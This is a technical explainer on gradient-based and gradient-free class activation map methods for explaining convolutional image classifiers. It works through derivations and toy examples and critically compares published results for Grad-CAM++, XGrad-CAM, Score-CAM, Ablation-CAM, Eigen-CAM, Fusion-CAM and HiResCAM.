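The ReLU means that negative gradients no longer count. To find the coefficients, the derivation borrows a condition from CAM, namely that the weighted feature maps should add up to the class score, $Y_c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$. It then inserts the formula for $\alpha_k^c$ without the ReLU, differentiates twice with respect to one cell and solves for that cell's coefficient. With $Y''$ and $Y'''$ for the second and third derivatives of $Y_c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$, the result is

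$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{Y''}{2Y'' + Y'''\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}}$$

Higher derivatives are expensive to compute in a large network, but an exponential makes them cheap. Grad-CAM++ sets $Y_c = \exp(S_c)$. In a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, $S_c$ changes linearly for small changes in a cell, so each differentiation of $\exp(S_c)$ just multiplies it by the gradient $g$ once more. The second derivative is $\exp(S_c)\,g^2$ and the third is $\exp(S_c)\,g^3$. The exponential cancels, and dividing through by $g^2$ leaves

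$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}}$$

for every cell with a nonzero gradient. One ordinary backward pass supplies everything in this formula.

In the example, the large dog's map adds up to 4 and the small dog's map to 1, so the coefficients are 1/6 and 1/3. The channel weights become 4/6 and 1/3. This reduces the imbalance, but the large dog is still twice as bright as the small one.

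### The objection of Lerma and Lucas

In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) reject the derivation of Grad-CAM++'s coefficients and argue that the coefficients make little difference in practice.

The condition borrowed from CAM gives one equation per class, with an unknown for every cell of every feature map, so infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy it. The derivation gets a single answer only by treating the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the answer is $\alpha = x$. They also find that the differentiation leaves out terms linking different cells.

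The choice of exponential is arbitrary as well. If we use $\exp(\lambda S_c)$ with $\lambda > 0$, the formula becomes $1/(2 + \lambda g \sum A)$, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer $\lambda = 1$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all coefficients approach one half. The formula also implies that multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten would change its Grad-CAM++ map, though the ranking of the classes and the Grad-CAM map would stay the same.

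Their practical objection is that $g\sum A$ is usually small compared with 2, so the coefficients are close to one half. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, most coefficients for a sample image lay between about 0.48 and 0.53, and the results were similar for 10,000 other images. If all coefficients are one half, they only rescale the heatmap, and the method becomes Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. Lerma and Lucas call this version Grad-CAM+ and note that some software already uses it under the name Grad-CAM.

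A calculation on the CAM toy example doesn't support this. The values in each feature map add up to 4, and the gradients are 0.25 and 0.125, so $g\sum A$ is 1 for the first map and 0.5 for the second. The Grad-CAM++ coefficients are therefore 1/3 and 0.4. After scaling, Grad-CAM++ gives the lower cells a brightness of 0.30, while Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM+ both give the exact value of 0.25.

The toy example is unusual, however, because it has only two feature maps. In a pooling network, $g\sum A$ is the class weight times the feature map's average, which is the map's contribution to the class score. If 2,048 feature maps share a score of 20, the average contribution is about 0.01 and the coefficient about 0.498. A few feature maps may contribute much more, but for most of them Lerma and Lucas are right. With gradients of 0.01 instead of 1 in the toy example, the correction for the small dog almost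 disappears, and the large dog is 3.9 times as bright as the small one, nearly the same as with Grad-CAM.

Lerma and Lucas also call the computation of the Grad-CAM++ coefficients numerically unstable because the denominator can come close to zero. They found coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241. Such extreme values can affect the heatmap only if the target layer's activation function allows negative values, because the denominator approaches zero only when $g\sum A$ is close to −2. After a ReLU the feature maps have no negative values, so the gradient $g$ must be negative, and Grad-CAM++ sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying by the coefficient.

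To compare the heatmaps themselves, Lerma and Lucas multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens the regions with low values, and gave the result to VGG-16. They considered a heatmap better if the network then gave the correct class a higher probability, much as in the average-drop test. They used 4,219 images for which the network had given the correct class a probability above 0.5. The table shows the geometric mean of the ratio between two methods' probabilities.

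| Comparison | Gradients of the score before softmax | Gradients of the probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ / Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ / Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ / Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The two methods are practically the same when they use gradients of the probability. Dropping the negative gradients accounts for about 70% of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, when they use gradients of the score, as Grad-CAM normally does. The remaining 6% is small on average, but the ratio varied between images. The standard deviation of its logarithm was 0.41, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. "Equivalent" is therefore too strong for single images, and Lerma and Lucas tested only one network.

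The test may also overstate how well both methods work. Without negative gradients, no feature map can have a negative weight, so the heatmap tends to cover more of the image and less of it is darkened. That could raise the probability even if the heatmap is no better at identifying what the network used.

### XGrad-CAM and its two axioms

Fu and colleagues proceeded in the opposite direction. They first wrote down two properties that channel weights should have, which they call axioms, and then looked for weights that come close to satisfying both. Sensitivity requires the total contribution of a feature map to the heatmap to equal the fall in the class score when one replaces the map with zeros:

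$$\alpha_k^c\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = S_c(A) - S_c(A \text{ without } A^k)$$

Conservation requires the whole heatmap, before the ReLU, to add up to the class score:

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = S_c(A)$$

In general, no set of weights satisfies both sensitivity and conservation. For example, two feature maps might each be enough to identify a dog, so that removing either one alone doesn't lower the class score. Under sensitivity, both maps would then have a contribution of zero, which would violate conservation. Fu and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of the deviations from the two axioms.

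They make this manageable with a fact about networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. For any given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so the layers after the target layer act as a linear function plus a constant:

$$S_c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ collects the effects of the bias constants in the later layers. Fu and colleagues also published a script that checks this equation on any image. If $\varepsilon$ is small, and removing one feature map hardly changes the gradients of the others, both axioms ask for the same thing, namely that each feature map should contribute $\sum g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$. Solving for the channel weight gives XGrad-CAM:

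$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,g^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

XGrad-CAM also averages the gradients, but it counts each cell in proportion to the value of the feature map there. Take a map with values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 and gradients of 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Grad-CAM's plain average is 0.05, because the three cells where the feature is absent pull it down. Those cells have no effect on XGrad-CAM's average, so the map gets a weight of 0.5. The map then contributes 2 in total, which is how much the score would fall without it if the later layers behaved linearly. With Grad-CAM's weight, it would contribute only 0.2.

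If all gradients in a feature map are equal, their weighted average equals their plain average. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM therefore produce the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling, such as ResNet-101. The choice between them matters only for networks like VGG or for earlier layers. Fu and colleagues measured the neglected terms on 1,000 images and found them small on average in the last spatial layers of five networks but large in shallow layers, so the justification for XGrad-CAM's weights is weaker there.

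### The three methods compared

All three methods give each feature map a single weight. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) warns that later layers may use some parts of a feature map and ignore others, which a single weight can't express.

| Method | Channel weight | Passes needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | $\frac{1}{N}\sum g$ | One forward, one partial backward | Equals CAM up to a constant in pooling networks, before the ReLU |
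| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(g)}{2 + g\sum A}$ | One forward, one partial backward | None that survives the objections to its derivation |
| XGrad-CAM | $\frac{\sum A g}{\sum A}$ | One forward, one partial backward | Same as Grad-CAM in pooling networks; elsewhere it satisfies both axioms approximately if the neglected terms are small |

Fu and colleagues ran all three on VGG-16. In one experiment, they masked the pixels with the top 20% of heatmap values and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. This is a test of faithfulness, although they describe it as a test of localization. In another experiment, five people looked at 100 photographs with objects of two classes and tried to say which class a heatmap explained. The heatmaps had added gradient detail, as in Guided Grad-CAM.

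| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability after masking | 46.9% | 49.4% | 49.1% |
| Correct class identified | about 71% | about 31% | about 70% |
| Deviation from sensitivity | 0.313 | far above 1 | 0.085 |
| Deviation from conservation | 0.303 | far above 1 | 0.051 |
| Seconds per image | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

The masking results differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, so they give little reason to prefer one method. XGrad-CAM's low deviations from the axioms are not independent evidence in its favor, since its weights come from minimizing those deviations. The very high deviations of Grad-CAM++ are partly due to scale. Its weights are much larger because it adds up gradients over the grid's 196 cells, while Grad-CAM averages them. This difference in scale disappears when the heatmap is scaled for display.

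The poor class identification with Grad-CAM++ is more serious. Fu and colleagues suggest that this may be because Grad-CAM++ doesn't satisfy the axioms, but the missing negative gradients explain it more directly. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a feature map that responds to cats can have a negative weight for "dog" in Grad-CAM, which helps to keep the cat out of the dog's heatmap. In Grad-CAM++ the weight can't be negative, and if the gradient is positive in some cells and negative in others, the cat map gets a positive weight for "dog". The masking test doesn't reveal this because ImageNet photographs usually contain only one class.

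These criticisms have not always reached the people who use the methods. The 2025 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* still describes Grad-CAM++ as improving spatial precision, especially for images with several objects. It also lists implementation invariance among the axioms behind XGrad-CAM. This property requires two networks that always give the same outputs to receive the same explanations, but Fu and colleagues say that gradient-based class activation methods violate it.

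Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognize 38 hand signs and used Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ to examine whether it used the hand or the background. They also removed and restored pixels in the order of their heatmap values, and checked whether the maps changed when they randomized the network's weights. They conclude that the predictions depend on the signing hand. The extra checks matter because the two methods start from the same feature maps and gradients, so if both highlight the hand, the second map adds little independent support to the first.

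## Weighting feature maps without gradients: Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM

Because a gradient describes only small changes, it can miss what a feature map contributes as a whole once the class score has levelled off. Suppose two feature maps respond to dogs, and let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if a map is present and 0 if someone removes it. Each map adds 5 to the dog score, but the later layers cap the score at 6:

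$$S = \min(6,\ 5a + 5b)$$

With both maps present, the score is 6, and small changes to either map don't affect it. Both gradients are therefore zero, so Grad-CAM gives the maps no weight, even though the score would be 0 without them. This is called saturation. A few ReLUs are enough to produce it, since the same cap can be written as $6 - \mathrm{ReLU}(6 - 5a - 5b)$.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, object to using gradients, which saturate, are noisy and can produce what the paper calls false confidence. To illustrate the last problem, they took three feature maps with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and kept only the part of the image that each one highlighted. The map with the highest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the class score least. This example is weaker than it looks, because a feature map adds its weight times its values to a Grad-CAM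 heatmap. A map with a high weight and low values may therefore rightly add little.

The saturation objection is also limited to networks like VGG and to layers before the last convolutional layer. In a network like ResNet-50, the gradient cannot saturate at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM already decomposes the class score exactly.

### Score-CAM

Score-CAM replaces the gradient with an experiment on the image:

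1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the target layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and scale its values to between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the enlarged map, which leaves the image visible where the map is high and blanks it out where the map is low.
4. Run each masked image through the network and record its class score $S_k$.
5. Apply softmax across the feature maps to get the channel weights, $\alpha_k^c = \exp(S_k)/\sum_j \exp(S_j)$.
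6. Add up the original feature maps with these weights and apply a ReLU.

The algorithm also subtracts the score of a baseline image from every $S_k$. The published version of *Score-CAM* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses an image of zeros as the baseline. But the subtraction doesn't change the weights, because softmax cancels any constant subtracted from all the scores.

The softmax matters much more. If the three masked images from the invented picture with rails, a locomotive and a pond have train scores of 6, 4 and 1, the weights are 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006, and the pond nearly disappears from the train map. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.05 instead, the weights are 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20, and the pond is 21% as bright as the rails. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so no weight can be more than 2.7 times another, even if a feature map is irrelevant. With logits, a difference of 10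 makes one weight 22,000 times another, so a few maps can determine the whole heatmap. Wang and colleagues define the network's output as a probability but call it a logit in the algorithm, and the two readings can give very different heatmaps.

Softmax weights are also always positive, so, as with Grad-CAM++, no feature map can count as evidence against a class. At a layer that follows a ReLU, the feature maps have no negative values either, so the final ReLU changes nothing.

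Another weakness is that the network was not trained on masked images. A masked photograph is a soft-edged patch on a blank background, and its score may reflect the shape of the patch or the missing surroundings as well as the visible content. In their 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues list sensitivity to mask design and heavy computation as recurring weaknesses of gradient-free methods.

A more basic problem is that the experiment tests a region of the image rather than the feature map that marked it. For example, a channel that responds to dog collars might have a weight of zero for "dog" in the final layer of ResNet-50, so that it has no effect on the dog score. But on a 7 by 7 grid, the cells around the collar also cover much of the dog's head, so the masked image may get a high dog score, which would give the channel a high weight. Score-CAM would then colour the collar because the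 network responds to the head next to it.

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet validation images. When they kept only the highlighted half of each image, the average drop in class probability was 31.5% for Score-CAM, against 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. The probability rose for 30.6% of the images with Score-CAM and for 19.6% with Grad-CAM. Score-CAM should do well on this kind of test, since it chooses its weights by how much of the class score remains after masking. Its lead was smaller when they removed or restored pixels step by step. The average probability during removal, where lower is better, was 0.077 against 0.089 for Grad-CAM. During restoration, where higher is better, it was 0.386 against 0.357.

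On 500 images in which the object filled at most half the picture, 63.7% of Score-CAM's total heat fell inside the object's box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM can also localize objects well when the classifier is poor, as Wang and colleagues show with an example from a VGG-16 whose accuracy was only 22.0%. They suggest that the noise in the map indicates how good the classifier is. The example is at least as much a warning that heat on the object is little evidence of whether the network has learned the class.

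### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image alone and intervene on the feature maps. They set one map to zero, run the remaining layers and note the new class score $S_c^{(k)}$. The channel weight is the relative fall:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(k)}}{S_c}$$

Unlike Score-CAM, this measures whether the network uses the channel. Dividing by $S_c$ only rescales the heatmap if the class score is positive. If the score is negative, the division reverses the sign of every weight, and the ReLU then keeps the evidence against the class.

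Removing one map at a time understates the importance of redundant maps. In the example with the capped dog score, removing either map lowers the score from 6 to 5, so each gets a weight of 1/6. That is better than the gradient's zero, but removing both would lower the score by 6. With a cap of 5 instead of 6, both weights would be zero again, because either map alone would be enough to reach the cap. A layer with 512 or 2,048 channels is likely to contain many that overlap in this way.

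In a pooling network, the formula has a simple form. Removing feature map $k$ lowers the score by its class weight times its average, $w_k^c \bar{A}^k$, so

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{S_c}\sum_k w_k^c\,\bar{A}^k A^k_{ij}$$

CAM uses the same sum without $\bar{A}^k$, so Ablation-CAM counts the strength of a feature map twice, once in the weight and once in the map itself. For example, suppose that on a 2 by 2 grid, one map has a value of 4 in a single cell and a class weight of 1, and another has a value of 1 in two other cells and a class weight of 0.5. CAM makes each of those two cells 12.5% as bright as the strongest cell, which matches their contributions to the score, while Ablation-CAM makes them only 6.25% as bright.

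In practice the difference seems to be small. On ResNet-50, Desai and Ramaswamy kept the top 20% of pixels and found an average drop of 31.01% for Ablation-CAM and 31.70% for Grad-CAM. They had expected a near tie because ResNet-50 has no stack of fully connected layers. The gap was larger on networks that have one. On AlexNet, with 20% of the pixels, the average drop was 76.38% for Ablation-CAM and 80.65% for Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, with 30% of the pixels, it was 38.85% and 43.36%.

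Grad-CAM++ did much worse in the same VGG-16 test, with a drop of 60.01%. Its original evaluation had found it better than Grad-CAM, but Desai and Ramaswamy point out that the heatmaps in that evaluation covered different numbers of pixels, which gave the larger ones an advantage. This supports the suspicion that masking tests reward heatmaps for leaving more of the image visible. However, Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM on AlexNet even when the areas were equal.

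### Eigen-CAM

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, use neither gradients nor class scores. For ResNet-50, one can write the last feature maps as a table $O$ with 49 rows, one per grid cell, and 2,048 columns, one per channel. A singular value decomposition, $O = U\Sigma V^\top$, finds the patterns that account for most of the values in the table. The heatmap is the projection on the first of these patterns:

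$$L = O V_1$$

The entries of $V_1$ act as channel weights. Among all weight vectors of the same length, $V_1$ gives the weighted sum of feature maps whose values have the largest sum of squares. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin call this the first principal component, although principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of each column first and their formulas do not.

In the invented picture, the rail map has a value of 4 on the rails, the locomotive map 3 on the locomotive and the water map 2 on the pond. The maps don't overlap, so the first component is the strongest map. Eigen-CAM therefore highlights the rails for "train", "boat" and every other class. If the water map had a value of 5, Eigen-CAM would highlight the pond for every class instead. The second component may pick out another object, as Bany Muhammad and Yeasin illustrate, but no component is linked to a particular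 class. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* also notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this as an advantage, because a wrong classification cannot distort the map. VGG-16 labelled one photograph "dogsled" with a probability of 0.543 and gave "collie" only 0.133, but Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie. The map correctly locates the dog but does not explain why the network answered "dogsled". Eigen-CAM's maps also barely changed when images were altered to fool the network, so they do not explain those errors either. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin infer from the stable maps that the alterations mainly affect the fully connected layers. The maps suggest that the dominant pattern in the feature maps survived, but smaller changes in the features could still have caused the wrong answer.

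Their main comparison is the share of ImageNet validation images without a correct box:

| Network | CAM | Grad-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.19% | 71.16% | 53.02% |
| VGG-16 | 57.20% | 56.51% | 47.67% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.09% | 74.26% | 46.28% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.37% | 75.29% | 55.07% |
| ResNet-101 | 48.34% | 64.84% | 55.26% |

The columns are not comparable. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin say that the earlier methods' boxes could count as correct only when the predicted class was correct, whereas Eigen-CAM's could count on every image because it doesn't use a class. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM's boxes failed on about 37.5% of correctly classified images, while Eigen-CAM's failed on 47.67% of all images. Objects in correctly classified images are probably easier to localize, so this doesn't prove that Grad-CAM's boxes are better, but it means the results are no longer evidence that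 Eigen-CAM's are better. The cut-off for drawing boxes also varied between 5% and 15%, depending on the network.

### Shapley values and optimized weights

Shapley values, which come from game theory, keep redundant feature maps from hiding each other's effects. They average a map's effect on the score over every order in which the maps could be added. In the example with the capped dog score, the first map added raises the score by 5 and the second raises it by 1, so each map gets (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. The two values add up to the full score of 6.

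| How a map is valued | First dog map | Second dog map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall when removed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 |

*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* describes Shap-CAM and Shapley-CAM as deriving channel weights from Shapley values. Computing these values exactly is infeasible because 512 channels have about $10^{154}$ subsets, so such methods need to approximate them or simplify the problem. In a pooling network, Shapley values offer no advantage over CAM, because each map adds its CAM contribution to the score regardless of the order in which the maps are added.

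Opti-CAM optimizes the channel weights directly. When a method does this, the quantity it optimizes is no longer independent evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Score-CAM has a milder form of this problem with the average drop metric.

### Combining both kinds of weighting

*FD-CAM* (2022) combines gradient-based and score-based channel weights. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, instead combine two finished heatmaps, normally from Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. They first set the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM values to zero. They then mask the image with each heatmap, use the class scores (less that of a black image) as weights, and add the two maps. Finally, they merge the result, $L_1$, with the Score-CAM map, $L_2$, pixel by pixel, after weighting both maps by their masked-image scores:

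$$L = s\,\max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - s)\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad s = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$$

Where the two heatmaps have similar values, the result is close to the higher value, and where they differ, it moves towards the average. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.895, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.58. The idea is that agreement indicates reliable evidence, but both heatmaps come from the same feature maps, so they can share the same error. Both also use a single weight for each feature map, a limitation that Taimeskhanov and colleagues note for Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM as well as Grad-CAM. The result is never below the average of the two heatmaps, so it tends to leave more of the image visible in a masking test.

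### What the extra computation buys

Score-CAM needs one forward pass for the original image and one for each channel in the target layer, so layers with more channels take more computation.

| Method | 512 channels (VGG-16) | 2,048 channels (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Score-CAM | 513 forward | 2,049 forward |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 forward, 512 partial forward | 1 forward, 2,048 partial forward |
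| Eigen-CAM | 1 forward | 1 forward |

Ablation-CAM's partial passes start at the target layer, so they need much less computation than full passes. At the last layer of ResNet-50 they are unnecessary, because the class weights and feature map averages directly determine the drops in the score. Eigen-CAM also has to compute the decomposition.

Dekdegue and colleagues measured the times on a 1080 Ti graphics card and compared the heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50. Their comparison includes Group-CAM, which masks the image with groups of similar feature maps so it needs fewer passes through the network.

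| Method | Seconds per image | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.028 | 26.32 | 61.19 | 18.23 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.027 | 22.53 | 64.48 | 18.30 |
| Score-CAM | 4.036 | 20.13 | 64.90 | 21.13 |
| Group-CAM | 0.498 | 19.29 | 65.48 | 17.86 |
| Fusion-CAM | 4.219 | 13.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 |

Score-CAM takes 144 times as long as Grad-CAM. Processing all 50,000 validation images would take 56 hours instead of 23 minutes. Score-CAM does better than Grad-CAM on average drop and insertion but worse on deletion. Group-CAM does better than Score-CAM on all three measures here and takes an eighth of the time.

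The extra computation has not produced a consistent gain. Dekdegue and colleagues tested three networks on six datasets, and Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM on average drop in 17 of the 18 combinations, but the size of its lead varies widely. With VGG-16 on ImageNet the lead was 0.9 points, whereas Wang and colleagues, who used a different way of masking, had found 16.3. On Dekdegue and colleagues' overall score, the difference between insertion and deletion, Score-CAM beat the less computationally demanding XGrad-CAM on only three of the six datasets. Fusion-CAM came first on all six, though it led Group-CAM by just 0.24 points on ImageNet.

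Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, yet their average drops in these results differ by 3.8 points. An earlier target layer, a modified network or a difference in the software could explain this. The gap is larger than the 2.4 points between XGrad-CAM and Score-CAM, so small differences in the table are poor grounds for choosing a method.

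A greedy search can explain an image without using feature maps. It divides the image into regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the class score most. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes, about as many as Score-CAM on ResNet-50. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, say that such searches perform best on insertion and deletion tests, but they list neither Score-CAM nor Ablation-CAM among their baselines for image classification. These searches, too, optimize something very close to what the tests measure.

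## Can Grad-CAM highlight regions the model does not use?

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number, so it treats a visual pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image, but the layers that compute the class score may treat it differently depending on location. Draelos and Carin argue that Grad-CAM can therefore highlight places that had no influence on the score, and they attribute the error to averaging the gradients. After averaging, each feature map can only add its own pattern to the heatmap, or that pattern with its signs reversed. If the network gives some locations more weight than others, or counts the pattern against the class in one corner, the heatmap does not show it.

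### One weight for four positions

Suppose a network has one feature map on a 2 by 2 grid, and its final layer has a separate weight for each position:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad w = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 2, and all of it comes from the top left cell. Replacing the 3 at the lower left with 0 or with 300 would leave the score at 2.

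The gradients equal the position weights, and Grad-CAM averages them to (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, so its heatmap is identical to the feature map. The brightest cell, at the lower left, is three times as bright as the top left but has no effect on the score. If the lower left had a weight of −1 instead of 0, the score would be 2 − 3 = −1 and Grad-CAM's weight would be 0.75. The lower left would still be the brightest cell, even though it would now lower the score.

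XGrad-CAM makes the same mistake. It weights the average by the values of the feature map, which gives 2 / 4 = 0.5 and the heatmap

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 1.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

This adds up to 2, so it satisfies both sensitivity and conservation exactly. But these two axioms only constrain totals, so a heatmap can satisfy them even if it puts the evidence in the wrong place.

Draelos and Carin's remedy is High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping (HiResCAM), which skips the averaging. It multiplies every cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

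$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which adds up to the score and is bright only in the cell that produced it. The ReLU and the scaling follow as in Grad-CAM, and the method needs the same forward pass and partial backward pass. The name is a little misleading, since the grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

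Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which locations raise the class score, on two conditions. The target layer must be the last convolutional layer, and only one fully connected layer may follow it. That layer has a weight $w^{k,c}_{ij}$ for every cell of every feature map, so the score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^{k,c}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient with respect to each cell is simply that cell's weight, $g^k_{ij} = w^{k,c}_{ij}$. The HiResCAM map is then

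$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^{k,c}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

and its values, before the ReLU, add up to $S_c - b_c$. These products are the same ones the network adds up to get the score, so the map is an exact decomposition, as with CAM. Draelos and Carin compare this to a linear regression $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, in which $w_1x_1$ is the contribution of the first input. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights for one feature map by their average, so its values are no longer the terms of the sum.

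*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) extends the proof to AxialNet, a network for three-dimensional chest scans. AxialNet uses one fully connected layer to compute a score for each horizontal slice, then averages the slice scores. Averaging over $H$ slices only divides every gradient by $H$, so the heatmap still consists of the terms that make up the score.

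Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for HiResCAM in networks with several fully connected layers. HiResCAM still leaves a cell blank if the cell has no influence on the score, because its gradient is then zero in any differentiable network. But a cell that does influence the score can also be blank. In the example with the capped dog score, both gradients are zero, so HiResCAM would show nothing.

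Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, offers a justification for HiResCAM that doesn't depend on how the network ends. Cai uses the Shapley value to divide the score among the grid cells instead of the feature maps. If the score is approximated by a linear function around the given image, each cell's Shapley value equals its value in the HiResCAM map. But the approximation has to hold even when many cells are zero, and it fails in cases like the capped dog score.

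Researchers also use HiResCAM where the proof doesn't apply. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring from aerial photographs, used HiResCAM and LayerCAM because both avoid spatial averaging, which matters when the animals are small and partly hidden. Unlike HiResCAM, LayerCAM first sets negative gradients to zero, so it ignores evidence against the class. The study applied both methods to Faster R-CNN, an object detector with many layers after the target layer. In such a network, avoiding spatial averaging removes one source of error, but the heatmap is not an exact account of the score.

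### Which networks the problem affects

The problem doesn't arise in many common networks. When a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM matches CAM, and Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM does too.

For Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to agree, the pooling alone is enough. Let the score be any function $F$ of the feature maps' averages $\bar{A}^k$, with as many nonlinear layers as one likes. The gradient is then

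$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \bar{A}^k}$$

which is the same in every cell of a feature map.

In *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) turned malicious software files into images and trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognize 17 families of them. Their network has global average pooling right after the target layer, followed by two fully connected layers with a ReLU between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps differed by 4 × 10⁻⁸ on average and by 3 × 10⁻⁷ at most, about the size of rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. The pooling is a better explanation for this agreement than the small 7 by 7 grid, which Bhavikatti and Stamp suggest, because pooling makes the two methods agree on a grid of any size.

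| Layers after the target layer | Do Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree? | Is HiResCAM exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, one linear layer (ResNet, DenseNet) | Yes | Yes |
| Global average pooling, several layers (the malware network) | Yes | No guarantee |
| One linear layer on the unpooled grid | No | Yes |
| Several fully connected layers on the unpooled grid (VGG) | No | No guarantee |

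The third row is the only one where HiResCAM both differs from Grad-CAM and is provably right. Few well-known classifiers fit that row, and Draelos and Carin had to build their own for their experiments. VGG matters more in practice. Grad-CAM's averaging can produce misleading heatmaps for VGG, but there is no proof that HiResCAM's heatmaps are right for it.

The choice of layer also affects whether Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. Cai points out that the layer just before the pooling is usually not the last convolutional layer, because a normalization step and a ReLU come in between. If someone takes the feature maps before that ReLU, the ReLU passes the gradient on in some cells and blocks it in others, so the gradients within a feature map are no longer equal and the two methods give different results. On ResNet-50, Cai measured an average drop of 16.9% for Grad-CAM and 18.0% for HiResCAM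 at the last convolutional layer, whereas both scored 13.8% at the layer before the pooling. The exact decomposition described for ResNet-50 holds only at the layer before the pooling. Users can tell whether averaging matters by checking whether all gradients within each feature map are equal.

### Bigger and rounder heatmaps

To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin removed the global average pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 and added both a convolutional layer with 512 feature maps and one fully connected layer. They trained both networks on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2012 and made heatmaps for the 1,449 validation images.

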